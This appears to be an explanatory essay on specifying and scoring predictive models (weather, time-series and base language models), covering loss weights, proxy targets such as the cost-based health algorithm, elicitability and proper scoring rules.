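# What alignment means for models trained only to predict: specifying, scoring and auditing forecasters and simulators

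## Models that only predict, and where their makers' intentions enter

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their builders and users intend. Most research on it concerns chat assistants and agents, which take instructions in ordinary language. Many large models take no instructions. They receive data about the past or present and return a prediction, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, the state of the atmosphere in six hours, or the next word of a document. Nobody tells these models what the prediction is for or trains them on human judgements of good and bad answers.

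### Four kinds of predictive model

A time-series forecaster continues a sequence of numbers. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Amazon. It takes up to 8,192 past values of a series, together with related series, and predicts up to 1,024 future values, even for kinds of series it wasn't trained on. For each future step it returns a set of quantiles, which are levels that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. For example, if the 90% quantile for tomorrow's river level is 3 metres, the forecast gives the river a 90% chance of staying below 3 metres.

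Weather models do something similar for the whole atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, has run its model AIFS Single operationally since February 2025. The model takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). It repeats this step on its own output to produce a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single processor.

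A learned simulator of physical motion uses the same loop on a smaller scale. It predicts where each particle in a tank of water will go next from the particles' recent positions, and repeating this step simulates a whole splash. DeepMind researchers built a well-known simulator of this type, for water and sand, in 2020. Little separates these simulators from weather models. *GraphCast* (2022), which presented an early machine-learned weather model, lists "learning simulation" among its keywords. In general, a forecaster returns a prediction of something not yet observed, usually as a probability or a distribution, while a simulator generates possible continuations of a situation.

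A base language model is one that has not been tuned on instructions or preferences, such as the original 2020 version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Drawing a word or fragment from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces whole documents, which is why some researchers treat base models as simulators of text.

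### Training on a loss

All four kinds learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far predictions are from the data. The computer makes a prediction for a case whose outcome is known and calculates the loss. It then shifts each of the model's internal numbers, its parameters, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters. The first phase of training for AIFS Single took 260,000 rounds of adjustment.

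The loss for AIFS Single is squared error. A temperature forecast two degrees out has a loss of 4 and one four degrees out has a loss of 16, so a few large misses can outweigh many small ones. For a base language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that word a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%.

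Training keeps whatever lowers the loss. If two sets of parameters reach the same loss, the loss gives no reason to prefer either one, even if the makers would dislike how one of them behaves.

### What a chat model has and a forecaster lacks

A chat model starts as a base language model, which its developer then trains further. In preference training, people (or models standing in for them) compare pairs of answers, and the training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The developer can also write down its intentions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) begins with an overview for human readers, and the rest consists of direct instructions to the model. The revision of 29 October 2026, which OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, arranges the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency,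 human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

A written specification does not guarantee that a model will follow it, but developers can test models against it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Spec. When OpenAI scored its models for compliance, GPT-4o reached 72% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 87%.

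Nobody could run that test on Chronos-2 or AIFS, which have no such document and could not process one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting*, point out that time-series models accept only numbers, so they cannot use news of a sudden policy change. They have a language model revise the numerical forecast using the text. This reintroduces further training, but the standard is still the recorded outcome, not anyone's preference. A base language model can process the text of the Spec, but only as another document to continue.

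### Five places where intent can enter

The makers' intentions can still enter a predictive model through the data, the target (the quantity the model predicts), the loss, the conditioning (the evidence supplied when it predicts) and the way people use the output.

A model's training data may reflect more of its makers' choices than they notice. AIFS learned mainly from ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past weather, and it starts each forecast from an analysis, ECMWF's best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. In 2026 ECMWF introduced a new version of the physics-based system that produces this analysis. ECMWF (2026) told its users that the new analysis was more accurate, yet AIFS forecasts that started from it were significantly worse. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report that errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. Further training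 on about five months of the new analyses recovered most of the lost accuracy. The makers wanted good forecasts from the best available estimate of the atmosphere, but the model had been trained on older estimates and had fitted their errors too. The choice of data was more deliberate for Chronos-2. Most large collections of time series contain unrelated single series, so Ansari and colleagues generated artificial groups in which one variable drives another, immediately or after a delay.

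The choice of target, meaning what the model is trained to predict, most directly reflects what particular people find useful. Moldovan and colleagues added wind at 100 metres and solar radiation at the surface because producers of renewable energy need them, and soil moisture because it matters for drought. Version 2, which went live in May 2026, added eleven variables describing ocean waves, and ECMWF (2026) says that it introduced new products in that upgrade in response to user requests. Makers can also restrict output values. An earlier AIFS often predicted negative rainfall, which the loss did not rule out, and Moldovan and colleagues fixed this with a final layer that sets negative values to zero. Makers also choose the form of the output. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts current models into four families, according to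 whether they return the parameters of a distribution, probabilities for a set of intervals, quantiles, or sampled futures.

In the loss, intent takes the form of weights. A weather model predicts many quantities in many places, and someone has to decide how much an error in each should count. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) writes out the loss behind GraphCast, which is, in plain notation,

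loss = average over lead times and grid cells of the sum, over variables and heights, of s × w × a × (predicted − actual)²

Here s puts the different variables on a common scale, w is a weight for height in the atmosphere, and a is the area of the grid cell. AIFS Single uses similar weights. Its makers set most of them by trial so that the main variables would contribute about equally, but deliberately gave less weight to soil moisture and vertical wind. At the surface, temperature has a weight of 1, total rainfall 0.025, and runoff (the water that drains off the land) 0.005. After scaling, a squared error in runoff therefore counts 1/200 as much as an equal squared error in temperature. The runoff forecasts may still be good, but someone who cares about floods would be unlikely to choose these weights, and the finished forecast doesn't show which weights were used.

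Conditioning can steer a model after training. Ansari and colleagues gave Chronos-2 a shop's sales history along with different plans for future promotions. The forecast settled near its lower level with no promotions and rose with heavy promotion. One plan had promotions that never stopped, which had no precedent in the shop's history, and there the forecast was high and its range much wider. They also tested the model on 1,582 river catchments in Germany, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match with the observed flow. The median score was 0.15 when the model had only past flow and 0.68 when it also had weather data, although it had never trained on river flow. Further training on the German rivers raised the median to 0.90, level with a specialised system. These tests used historical data. Someone predicting future flow would have to supply forecast rain instead, and should expect lower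 scores.

### The flood gate and the 5% threshold

How people use a prediction can matter as much as how the model was trained. Suppose a river authority controls a flood gate. Closing it for a day costs 10,000 in halted shipping and staff time. A flood that arrives while the gate is open costs 200,000, and closing the gate prevents all of that damage. Each morning the authority receives a probability of flooding, p, and must decide how high p has to be to justify closing the gate.

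Closing costs 10,000 whatever the river does. Leaving the gate open costs 200,000 with probability p and nothing otherwise, an average of 200,000 × p. Closing is the cheaper course when

200,000 × p > 10,000, that is, when p > 10,000 / 200,000 = 0.05.

So the authority should act whenever the probability exceeds 5%. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the general rule that a user who can avoid a loss L by paying C should act when the probability is greater than C/L. If the closed gate still let through 40,000 in damage, the loss avoided would be 160,000 and the threshold 6.25%. The rule assumes that the authority cares about average cost over many days and can put a figure on every kind of harm. Palmer and Richardson openly accept the second assumption, since the loss in disasters includes human suffering.

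With a threshold this low, the most likely outcome is a bad guide. When the chance of a flood is 10%, the most likely outcome is no flood, and an authority told only that would leave the gate open. Over a hundred such mornings it would suffer about ten floods and lose 2,000,000, whereas closing the gate every time would have cost 1,000,000. A landowner downstream who must spend 5,000 to protect goods worth 10,000 has a threshold of 50% and should do nothing on those mornings. Both can use the same probability to decide, but a forecast of only "flood" or "no flood" depends on a threshold that someone else chose.

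### Three ways for a forecast to be good

Long before machine learning, meteorologists faced the problem that a forecast can score well without being useful. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's actual judgment. Quality is the match between forecasts and what happened. Value is the benefit people gain by using the forecasts to make decisions.

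A forecast's quality, or how closely it matches what happens, often differs from its value to the people who use it. A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is a high-quality forecast but of little use to anyone. The guide also describes a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. That forecast would do very badly on most standard scores, but a human forecaster preparing a public bulletin might find it very valuable. If floods came on one day in a hundred, a model for the flood gate that predicted "no flood" every day would be right 99% of the time but would save the authority nothing. Murphy warned that value may not even rise steadily with quality unless the assessment of quality accounts for its many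 aspects.

Palmer and Richardson measure a forecasting system's value as the share of the possible saving it captures. With floods on one day in a hundred and no forecast, the authority does best never to close the gate, at an average cost of 2,000 a day. With perfect foresight it would close the gate only on flood days, at an average cost of 100. A system that brought the average down to 1,050 would capture half of the possible saving, so its value would be 0.5. Palmer and Richardson calculated this value for forecasts of more than 5 millimetres of rain in a day over Europe in the summer of 2014. ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast added no value beyond long-run frequencies for users with a very low or very high ratio of cost to loss. The river authority's ratio, 5%, is towards the low end. The ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts whose spread represents uncertainty, was useful to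 a much wider range of users.

Consistency is harder to apply to a model than to a human forecaster, who can believe 3% and announce 6% to be on the safe side. The CAWCR guide allows that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss is costly, as with fog at airports. But if the user knows the threshold, it already accounts for the cost of a miss, and raising 3% to 6% would make the authority spend 10,000 to avoid an expected loss of 6,000. A model has no private opinion for its forecast to contradict, but its published output can still leave out uncertainty that the evidence warrants. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy, who called the habit of ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency". The usual means of keeping a model to this standard are proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for reporting its true probabilities,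 and calibration, the agreement of stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

### Whether "alignment" is the right word

Some people think none of this concerns alignment. They see a weather model as an instrument, like a barometer. It has no instructions to disobey, and engineers already have exact words for its faults, such as bias and unreliability. Calling it misaligned suggests that it has a will and gives nobody a new way to repair it. They also object that if the word applied to a weather model, it would apply to a badly made thermometer too.

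Others count any gap between what training optimises and what people want as an alignment problem, whether or not the model has aims. They argue that accuracy cannot be the only standard when the measure of accuracy is itself in question. ECMWF met such a case in May 2026, when forecasts from the new AIFS Single were less artificially smooth than before but slightly worse by the usual error scores. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged it "a more useful forecast, even if it is less skilful by those metrics". The makers preferred the new model because it served a purpose that the error scores did not measure.

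Defenders of the instrument view can rightly answer that Murphy's distinction between quality and value already covers this case. For weather models the disagreement is largely about vocabulary, but it has more substance where nobody can list the uses in advance. The river authority can write down its costs, derive the 5% figure and check whether a forecaster serves it well. The makers of a base language model cannot do the same for every document someone might ask it to continue. In that case the older terms, accuracy and reliability, omit much of what people want from the model.

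## Stating what is to be predicted and in what form

Work on a forecaster starts with a specification, a statement of what the model should output and what the output is for. A request such as "forecast next week's demand" leaves most of that open. It doesn't specify whether one number is enough to represent the possible outcomes or, if it is, which number to use. There may also be no record of demand, because a shop usually records only its sales, which can't exceed the stock on the shelf. The makers have to settle these points before training the model.

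### One belief and three best forecasts

A shop stocks a spare part. Next week's demand for it will be 0 with probability 0.6, 10 with probability 0.3 and 100 with probability 0.1. A forecaster knows these probabilities exactly but has to report one number.

If the shop scores the forecast by absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, the best report is 0. Its average error is 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 13, and every other number does worse. Under squared error the best report is 13, the average demand, even though demand will never actually be 13. A third score, pinball loss, charges different prices for forecasting too low and too high. At the 95% level it is

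0.95 × (outcome − forecast) when the outcome is above the forecast, and
0.05 × (forecast − outcome) when it is below.

Now the best report is 100. Raising the forecast from 10 to 11 lowers the loss by 0.95 if demand is 100, which has probability 0.1, and raises it by 0.05 if demand is 10 or less, which has probability 0.9. The expected reduction of 0.095 exceeds the expected increase of 0.045, and the same is true of every further unit up to 100.

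| Forecast | Average absolute error | Average squared error | Average pinball loss at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **13** | 1,030 | 12.35 |
| 13 | 17.4 | **861** | 8.70 |
| 100 | 87 | 8,430 | **4.35** |

In statistics, a functional is a rule that turns a distribution into a single value. The mean is the probability-weighted average, here 13. The median, here 0, has at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. The 95% quantile is 100, because demand has only a 90% chance of being 10 or less. The mean minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. A quantile minimises expected pinball loss, and its level depends on the loss's separate penalties for forecasting too high and too low.

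As with the flood gate, the shop's costs determine which of these it needs. If a missed sale loses 19 in profit and an unsold part costs 1 to store, the shop should stock the 95% quantile of demand, because 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95.

### Disclosing the score or giving a directive

Organisations often ask for "a forecast" and decide later how to score it. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, used a simulated asset to show that the choice of score can put a constant guess ahead of an informed forecast. The asset's value averages 1 but swings widely. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the values and forecasts the true mean each day, while an "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist narrowly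 beat the statistician on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The pessimist also won when the error was measured as a percentage of the outcome, and the optimist won when it was measured as a percentage of the forecast.

The statistician had lost by reporting the mean, not knowing that forecasts would be scored by absolute error. Values like these are usually small and occasionally very large, so their median is less than half their mean. Once the statistician knew the scoring rule and reported the median, the average error fell to 0.86, well below the pessimist's.

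Gneiting concludes that a request for a point forecast, meaning a single number, needs one of two additions. The person asking can disclose the scoring function in advance, so that the forecaster can work out the best report. Or they can give a directive, which names the functional to report, such as the mean or the 90% quantile. They must then score the reports with a function that is consistent for that functional. A scoring function is consistent for the mean, say, if reporting the mean of one's distribution always gives the best expected score, whatever the distribution. It is strictly consistent if no other report does as well. (Murphy's consistency is a separate idea.)

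Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, suggest that a decision-maker who knows the losses caused by forecast errors should use those losses as the score, and should otherwise name a functional. Forecasting handbooks often advise using several error measures, and Gneiting agrees, as long as all of them are consistent for the same functional.

Businesses have often done neither. In the three most recent of four surveys that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error. That score rewards forecasts that are far too low, because a forecast of demand that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by any percentage. A company that ranks its demand forecasters by this score encourages them to forecast too low, which can leave it short of stock.

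A model trained only to predict can't follow a written instruction about what to predict, so its training loss has to specify this. A model trained on squared error will tend towards means and one trained on absolute error towards medians, regardless of how the product page describes the output. Developers who want several quantiles usually sum the pinball loss over those quantile levels and all future time steps, according to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of time-series models.

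Small changes to a loss can therefore change which forecast is best. Suppose the shop wants more accurate forecasts for busy weeks and multiplies each squared error by that week's demand. Gneiting proves that weighting a score by the outcome changes the best forecast, and gives the formula for the new one. Here it is the average of demand squared divided by the average of demand, 1,030 / 13, or about 79, which is six times the mean. The weights in the AIFS loss don't have this effect, because they depend on the variable and the height and not on the weather that occurs. They change how much each variable counts toward the loss but leave the mean as the best forecast for each.

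### Summaries that no score can reward

Scoring can enforce a directive to report a functional only if the functional is elicitable, meaning that at least one scoring function is strictly consistent for it. Means and quantiles are elicitable, but the variance is not.

No score can make reporting the true variance always the unique best choice. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, credits the argument for this to the economist Kent Osband. Suppose such a score existed. If demand is certain to be 0, the variance is 0, so the best report is 0. The same is true if demand is certain to be 100. Now let a coin toss decide between the two cases. The expected score of any report is the average of its expected scores in the two cases, and a report of 0 was best in both, so it is still best. But demand is now 50 away from its mean whichever way the coin falls, so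 the true variance is 2,500, which contradicts the assumption that reporting the true variance is always best.

If two distributions share the same value of an elicitable functional, every mixture of them must share it too. Variance fails this test because mixing two distributions with the same variance but different means gives a larger variance. Brehmer shows that the mean and variance are elicitable as a pair, since they carry the same information as the average outcome and the average squared outcome, which are each elicitable. So a maker can train a model to output the mean and variance together, but no loss will train it to output the variance alone for all the distributions that may arise.

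Banks have the same problem, because they often measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Gneiting proved that expected shortfall, which he calls conditional value-at-risk, is not elicitable, and this may explain why so few people had tried to evaluate forecasts of it. Fissler and Ziegel later proved that it becomes elicitable when the forecaster also reports the quantile at which the worst cases begin. They also note that the mode, or most likely value, is not elicitable for quantities that vary continuously, such as rainfall or price.

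### Point, quantile, parametric or trajectory

All of this concerns single numbers for single moments, but most forecasts cover many future steps, and their makers also have to choose a form for the output. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) distinguish four forms in *Foundation Model Forecasts*. A point forecast gives one number per step. A quantile forecast gives values at several quantile levels for each step. A parametric forecast gives the parameters of a standard distribution for each step, such as the mean and variance of a bell curve. A trajectory forecast gives a set of possible futures, each running from the first step to the last.

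Four researchers at Siemens classified 53 time-series models published between 2017 and October 2025 by the richest output each one offered. Of these, 28 gave only point forecasts, 7 gave parametric forecasts, 7 gave quantiles and 11 gave trajectories, so two-thirds offered nothing beyond point or parametric forecasts. The researchers also set out six tasks that people use forecasts for. The table gives an example of each task and the form of forecast that is sufficient for it without further assumptions.

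| Task | Example | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals for each step | Furnace temperature, minute by minute | A distribution for each step |
| A band for the whole path | River discharge over seven days at a dam | Trajectories |
| Probability of an event over the period | Weekly deliveries exceeding a warehouse's capacity | Trajectories |
| Crossing a threshold | When a machine's vibration first passes its safety limit | Trajectories |
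| Totals over a window | Demand during a week-long promotion | Means for the expected total, trajectories for its distribution |
| Scenarios | Passenger loads for testing a metro system | Trajectories |

Five of the six involve several steps at once, and a separate distribution for each day can be perfectly accurate and still be useless for them. Suppose a forecast gives each of the next two days a 50% chance of being dry, and a builder needs both to be dry. If dry and wet days always alternate, the probability of two dry days is 0. If the days are independent, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the weather never changes from one day to the next, it is 0.5. The daily forecast is identical in all three cases, so the builder can't use it to work out the probability of two dry days.

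Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove this for continuous quantities as well. They take any two daily distributions and join them in two ways, first pairing high values on one day with high values on the other, then pairing high with low. Each day's distribution stays the same, but events that depend on both days get different probabilities. The range of possible probabilities widens as more days are included. If a machine has a 10% chance of passing its safety limit on each of seven days, the chance that it does so at least once in the week could be anywhere from 10%, if it passes the limit either every day or not at all, to 70%, if it never does so on more than one day. If the days are independent, the chance is 52%. Engineers often assume independence because it simplifies the calculation, but high readings tend to come in runs, and the assumption then underestimates how long a machine stays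 above its limit once it goes over.

These facts also determine which forms can replace which. Trajectories convert to any other form by counting. If 30 of 100 simulated futures have a dry Tuesday, the forecast for Tuesday is 30%. Converting separate forecasts for each step into trajectories requires adding the dependence between steps, usually with a copula, a function that describes how several quantities move together. A forecaster might estimate this dependence from past data, but can't check it against the forecast itself. A point forecast needs even more information added. A common method, conformal prediction, adds intervals based on past errors and can guarantee that 95% of outcomes fall inside them, but it doesn't give the probability of a particular event.

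Quantile forecasts also lose information at the extremes. A model trained on the levels 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% would describe the shop's demand with six zeros and three tens. These numbers leave out the week with a demand of 100, and their average is about 3, while the true mean is 13. Perez-Diaz and colleagues advise retraining with more extreme levels instead of extrapolating.

Trajectories take more compute to produce and more space to store, and estimating rare events requires many of them. With 100 simulated futures, an estimate of the worst 1% depends on a single one. Amazon's first Chronos model produced trajectories, while Chronos-2 returns quantiles, and its makers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts after the change. This is probably a good trade for a shop that restocks every day, but a shop that orders once a month needs the distribution of the month's total,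 which quantiles for each day don't provide. Trajectories can also have the right spread on each day but the wrong persistence from one day to the next, and scores that treat each step separately can't detect that error. The paper says that per-step scores are sufficient for totals over a window, but this is true only for the expected total, not for its distribution.

Base language models produce trajectories by design. The probability of a passage is the product of each word's probability given the words before it, so the dependence between words is part of the model.

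### When the target stands in for something else

A maker can choose the right functional and form and still choose the wrong quantity to predict. Data rarely contain exactly what people care about, so the target is often a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of an unrecorded one.

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing care and appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial models to select patients. By industry estimates, such models score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used one such model's inputs, target and scores from a large academic hospital, linked to the patients' later medical records. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th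 percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The model used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next. Its inputs did not include race. At the 97th percentile of the model's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

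The model did well at predicting costs, which were its target. Among the riskiest 5% of patients, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, and the two groups' costs were also close at every other level of risk. The gap came from the target. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues link to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, to lower trust in the health system, and to discrimination. A more accurate model of costs would have reproduced that difference more faithfully, so reducing the loss could not have fixed the problem.

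There were reasons to choose cost as the target. The programme aims partly to save money, sick people cost more on average, and the Society of Actuaries also used cost when it evaluated the ten most widely used models. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and that they raise some kinds of spending, such as primary care. To see how much the choice of target mattered, they trained three new models in the same way on different targets and looked at the patients each one placed in the top 3%.

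| Trained to predict | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting health instead of cost reduced the costs captured by about a quarter and nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no model has in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

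Doctors made the final decisions but corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made 26.9% of them Black.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed them by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together they then kept the model's inputs and training method and changed only the target, to an index combining health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

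New York's regulators identified the product, which the study did not name, as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group. In a letter quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they told the company to either show that the model did not discriminate or stop using it. They sent the letter on 25 October 2019, a day after the study appeared, and argued that state law forbids insurers to rely on a discriminatory algorithm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. They objected to the target, writing in a passage that appears in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* that a model that relies on past spending favours patients who have had better access to care.

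The new target is still a proxy. Doctors can only record conditions in patients they see, so a count of diagnoses may understate illness among the people with the least access to care. The programme is also meant to help the patients who would benefit most from it, and Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume these are the sickest. Testing that assumption would require comparing similar patients with and without the extra care, because even an accurate forecast of their health would not show how much the care helps them.

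## Choosing the scoring rule

Most of the forecasting tasks in the last section need a probability or a distribution, which is harder to score than a single predicted value. If a model forecasts a 70% chance of a flood on a given day, neither a flood nor a dry day directly shows whether 70% was right. A scoring rule sets a penalty for every combination of forecast and outcome, and the average penalty over many days shows which forecaster did better. When developers use the rule as a training loss, it also determines which probabilities the model learns to report.

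### Rules that favour the true probability

Suppose a forecaster reports a distribution P while outcomes really follow a distribution Q. The expected penalty, S(P, Q), is the average penalty over outcomes drawn from Q. A scoring rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

so that no report has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, stated the general condition in 1956.

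Brier's score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let the true probability of rain be 0.7 and the report be q. The penalty is (1 − q)² with probability 0.7 and q² with probability 0.3, so on average it is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = q² − 1.4q + 0.7 = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term is zero when q is 0.7 and positive otherwise, so reporting the true probability minimizes the expected penalty, and no other report does as well. The remaining 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3, the expected penalty for even a perfect forecaster, because the rain itself is uncertain. For any true probability p, the same steps give an expected penalty of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the Brier score is strictly proper. The proof assumes that p stays fixed as q varies, so it fails if publishing the forecast changes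 the probability of rain.

Leaving out the square makes the rule improper. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected absolute error of a report q is 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. Reporting 1 gives an expected error of 0.3, while reporting the true probability gives 0.42. When the true probability is below one half, reporting 0 minimizes the expected error. A flood model trained on this loss would report 0 on a morning with a 10% chance of flooding, and the river authority, whose threshold is 5%, would leave its gate open.

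Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome has the same effect, since that probability is 1 minus the absolute error. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, note that people often suggest this linear score. They show that for quantities such as temperature it favours a narrow spike at the most likely value over the true distribution.

Accuracy, the share of cases in which the outcome rated more likely happens, is proper but not strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.7, every report above 0.5 has the same expected accuracy, whether it is 0.51 or 0.99.

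Brier's concern about dishonest forecasters does not apply to models, which have nothing to gain by lying. Bröcker and Smith justify proper rules without assuming any motive. They point out that, under an improper rule, a forecast can score worse than another even when the outcome is drawn from the first forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel give a more direct reason for using proper rules in training. A rule is strictly proper exactly when a model can achieve the lowest average loss only by giving the correct distribution for essentially every input. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training on such a rule should therefore lead towards the true probabilities.

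### The log score and language models

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. When the true probability is 0.7, the expected penalty for reporting q is

−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q).

The expected penalty has slope −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7. The penalty is lowest there, at 0.611, and reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.765. The minimum is the entropy of the true distribution. The excess, here 0.154, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the report is from the true distribution.

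The usual loss for base language models is the expected log score, known in machine learning as cross-entropy. Minimising it is the same as choosing the model that gives the training data the highest probability, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. If "rain" follows a certain opening 70% of the time in the training text, the lowest loss comes from giving "rain" a probability of 70%. Because the log score is proper, the best model matches the frequencies in the text, even if they differ from how often it actually rains. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the losses for the separate words add up to the log score of the whole document.

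The log score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, which makes it simple to compute. Bröcker and Smith report that, for continuous quantities, it is in effect the only smooth proper score that ignores the rest of the forecast. It has two drawbacks. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. Also, a forecast of 19 degrees gets no credit for being close when the temperature turns out to be 20.

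In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe a problem with the log score in a forecasting competition that year. Entrants submitted smooth probability curves for quantities that could take only discrete values, so the log score's strict propriety for continuous outcomes did not apply. This gave entrants an incentive to put artificially tall spikes on the possible values.

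### The CRPS, for forecasts of a number

Meteorologists more often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for quantities such as temperature and rainfall. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. If the outcome is y, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. For each x, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most x?", and the integral adds up the scores for every possible x. An equivalent form is easier to calculate:

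CRPS(F, y) = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, without which the best forecast would always be a single number.

In the shop example, demand for a spare part is 0, 10 or 100 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two independent draws from this distribution differ by 21 on average, and the credit for spread is half of that, 10.5. If demand turns out to be 0, the average distance between a draw and the outcome is 13, and subtracting the credit gives a CRPS of 2.5. The CRPS is 4.5 if demand is 10 and 76.5 if demand is 100, so its probability-weighted average is 10.5. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, and the best single number, 0, had an average error of 13. Both scores are in units of spare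 parts, so the shop can compare the two kinds of forecast.

The CRPS scores one quantity at a time, so it doesn't measure whether a forecast gets the dependence between days or places right. Gneiting and Raftery introduced the energy score, which extends the CRPS by replacing differences between numbers with distances between whole sequences or maps. It is strictly proper for these too.

### Fair scores for small ensembles

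A weather model usually represents its forecast distribution by an ensemble, and running many members during training is expensive. ECMWF has trained a weather ensemble on a version of the CRPS. Its high-resolution model needed about a week on 128 processors with only two members, according to Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*. For an ensemble of M members x₁ to x_M, the ordinary formula is

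CRPS = (1/M) × Σ |x_j − y| − 1/(2M²) × ΣΣ |x_j − x_k|.

The double sum compares every member with every member, including itself. With two members, half of these comparisons are of a member with itself and always give zero, so the formula gives only half the proper credit for spread. As a result, ensembles that are too narrow score too well. The fair CRPS counts only pairs of different members:

fair CRPS = (1/M) × Σ |x_j − y| − 1/(2M(M − 1)) × ΣΣ |x_j − x_k|.

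With this correction, the best members are those that behave like draws from the same distribution as the outcome.

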